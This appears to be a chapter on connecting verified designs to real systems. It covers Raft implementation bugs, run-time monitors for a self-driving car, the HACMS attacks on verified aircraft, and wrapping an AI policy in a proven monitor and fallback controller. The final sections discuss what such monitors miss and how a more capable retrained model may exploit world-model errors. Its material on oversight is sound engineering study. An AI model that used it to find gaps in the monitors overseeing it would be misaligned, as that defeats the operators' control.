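Many systems have a verified design but no proof connecting it to the code. Raft, for example, is a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. It has a machine-checked proof and a formal specification in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change step by step. But programmers have written hundreds of implementations by following a detailed guide.

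In 2026, Lim and two colleagues at the testing company Antithesis reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested. The bugs all broke Raft's main guarantee, that every server carries out the same commands in the same order. In the test, a client sent random commands to three servers while the test environment disrupted the network, and each server kept a running checksum of the commands it had carried out. In one run, the servers agreed on the first 243 commands, but then one of them carried out a different 244th command.

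The most serious bug in HashiCorp's implementation came from a shortcut. Raft divides time into numbered terms and lets servers elect one leader for each. The protocol assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts on another. HashiCorp's code instead handled heartbeats, the short messages that show a leader is still active, on a separate thread. This allows the following sequence:

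1. Server C votes for A in term 7, but the network delays the vote.
2. C then votes for B in term 8, and B becomes leader.
3. The old vote arrives, so A believes that it leads term 7. A client sends it command X.
4. While A is preparing to record X, a heartbeat from B arrives, and the separate thread changes A's term to 8.
5. A labels X as a command from term 8 and sends it out, while B gives another command, Y, the same position and term. Some servers carry out X and others Y.

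HashiCorp's code also broke a rule for updating a server that has fallen behind. The server should discard its old record of commands if it conflicts with the new data, but the code kept it. The server could then reject every later update. The TLA+ specification doesn't cover this part of Raft, so code proved to meet that specification could still have had the bug.

Antithesis sells the platform that found these bugs, so it has an interest in the result. But it published the test and a detailed bug report for HashiCorp's code, which others can check. Lim also argues that programmers who started without a formal specification would produce many more bugs. The specification also helped with the testing by supplying the guarantee to test.

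### When the surroundings leave the model

The surroundings can change even if the code and configuration stay the same. Suppose engineers have proved that a self-driving car can always stop within the 100 metres its sensors can see. A car travelling at speed v needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v² / (2μg)

where t is the delay before it brakes, μ measures the grip between the tyres and the road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The world model assumes that μ is at least 0.4, which we can take to include wet roads. At 90 kilometres an hour, or 25 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, the car needs at most 92 metres.

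Then it snows, and μ falls to 0.2. The car now needs 172 metres. The theorem is still true of the model, but the car no longer meets the requirement.

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions or the specification still hold. Here it could estimate μ from how much the wheels slip and hand control to a fallback controller when the estimate falls too low. The fallback controller would slow the car to 67 kilometres an hour, a speed from which it can again stop within 100 metres. This is the simplex arrangement described earlier.

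The switch can come too late. If the car is travelling at 90 when it first detects the snow, it can't stop before reaching an obstacle 120 metres ahead, which is beyond the range of its sensors. Engineers could have the fallback controller take over whenever the temperature approaches freezing, but the car would then drive slowly on many cold, dry days. The fallback controller also needs its own world model, because it too relies on a minimum grip.

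Engineers can derive run-time monitors from the specification. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), John Hatcliff describes HAMR, a set of tools for building systems on seL4. Engineers write a contract for each component once, and HAMR uses it for proof, testing and run-time monitoring. This prevents the monitor from checking an outdated version of the requirement.

A monitor cannot detect what its sensors miss. If the monitor and the main controller rely on the same camera software and it misses a cyclist, both will treat the road as clear. A monitor also can't detect a kind of harm that the specification omits. Some properties are impossible to check by watching a single run. Checking confidentiality, for instance, requires comparing two runs that differ in a secret. And a requirement that something eventually happen is never violated at any particular moment, unless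 it includes a deadline.

The monitor's own rule can also be too strong, like the A320's braking rules at Warsaw.

### Attacking verified aircraft: HACMS

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that built vehicles partly from verified software and then paid professionals to attack them. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results. The main vehicles were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots.

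The attackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of the quadcopter.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out many memory errors. They proved that the software would reject any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The attackers had another six weeks with all the code and design documents, but failed to disrupt the quadcopter by radio.

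For the next test, the researchers added a computer running seL4. One partition held the security-critical code, and another held Linux with unverified camera software. The attackers received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, but in six weeks they could neither break out of it nor disrupt the flight. When they destroyed the camera software during one test flight, the quadcopter kept flying normally.

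The final phase added a geofence, a run-time monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. The researchers proved its code correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In a demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave the area.

This is strong evidence that verified parts can protect a larger, mostly unverified system, because attackers with the same access and the same amount of time had broken into the original vehicles. Heiser reports that DARPA also invited people at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. But failed attacks can't prove that no attack exists. The first two phases excluded physical access, and the programme assumed throughout that the hardware was correct. The proofs covered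 security properties, so they didn't guarantee that the quadcopter would avoid a tree. Launchbury and Richards worked for DARPA.

### Updating an AI model

Retraining an AI model can change all of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so verifying only a small part of the model again may not be enough. A proof about the old weights gives no guarantee about the new ones, even if both models behave the same in every test.

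HACMS suggests a way around this. The isolation proof did not depend on which programs ran in the Linux partition, so it still applied after the attackers replaced them. ABB, which makes control systems for energy and transport, has evaluated a similar seL4-based design that lets engineers update less critical software without disturbing the certified safety functions next to it.

For an AI system, let G(π) be the policy π with a monitor and a fallback controller around it. With φ as the probability of an accident and m as the world model, engineers would try to prove that

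for every π, φ(G(π), m) ≤ δ

where δ is the accepted risk. The developer could then retrain the AI model as often as necessary without a new proof, provided that the monitor, the fallback controller and their connections to the rest of the system stayed the same.

This works only if nothing else in the guarantee depends on the AI model. Suppose the proof for the self-driving car assumes that its recogniser misses at most one cyclist in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the probability of recognising n cyclists without a miss would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at about n = 30,000, so engineers need roughly that many tests without a miss to have 95 per cent confidence in the assumption. After retraining the recogniser, they need to test it again, and they can reuse the same recordings only if nobody used them to train or select the new version.

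An update can also change the specification without anyone editing it. If a neural network determines what counts as a pedestrian, retraining it changes the meaning of "never come within two metres of a pedestrian". A more capable AI model may find plans that exploit errors in the world model that its predecessor never encountered. The proof would still cover every policy, but only relative to that world model.

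A guarantee that depends on particular weights has to identify them exactly, for example by a cryptographic fingerprint. The system can then refuse to load any other version until engineers have repeated the proofs and measurements for it. An operator who uses a model over the internet may be unable to enforce this check, because the company that runs the model can replace the weights without the operator noticing.
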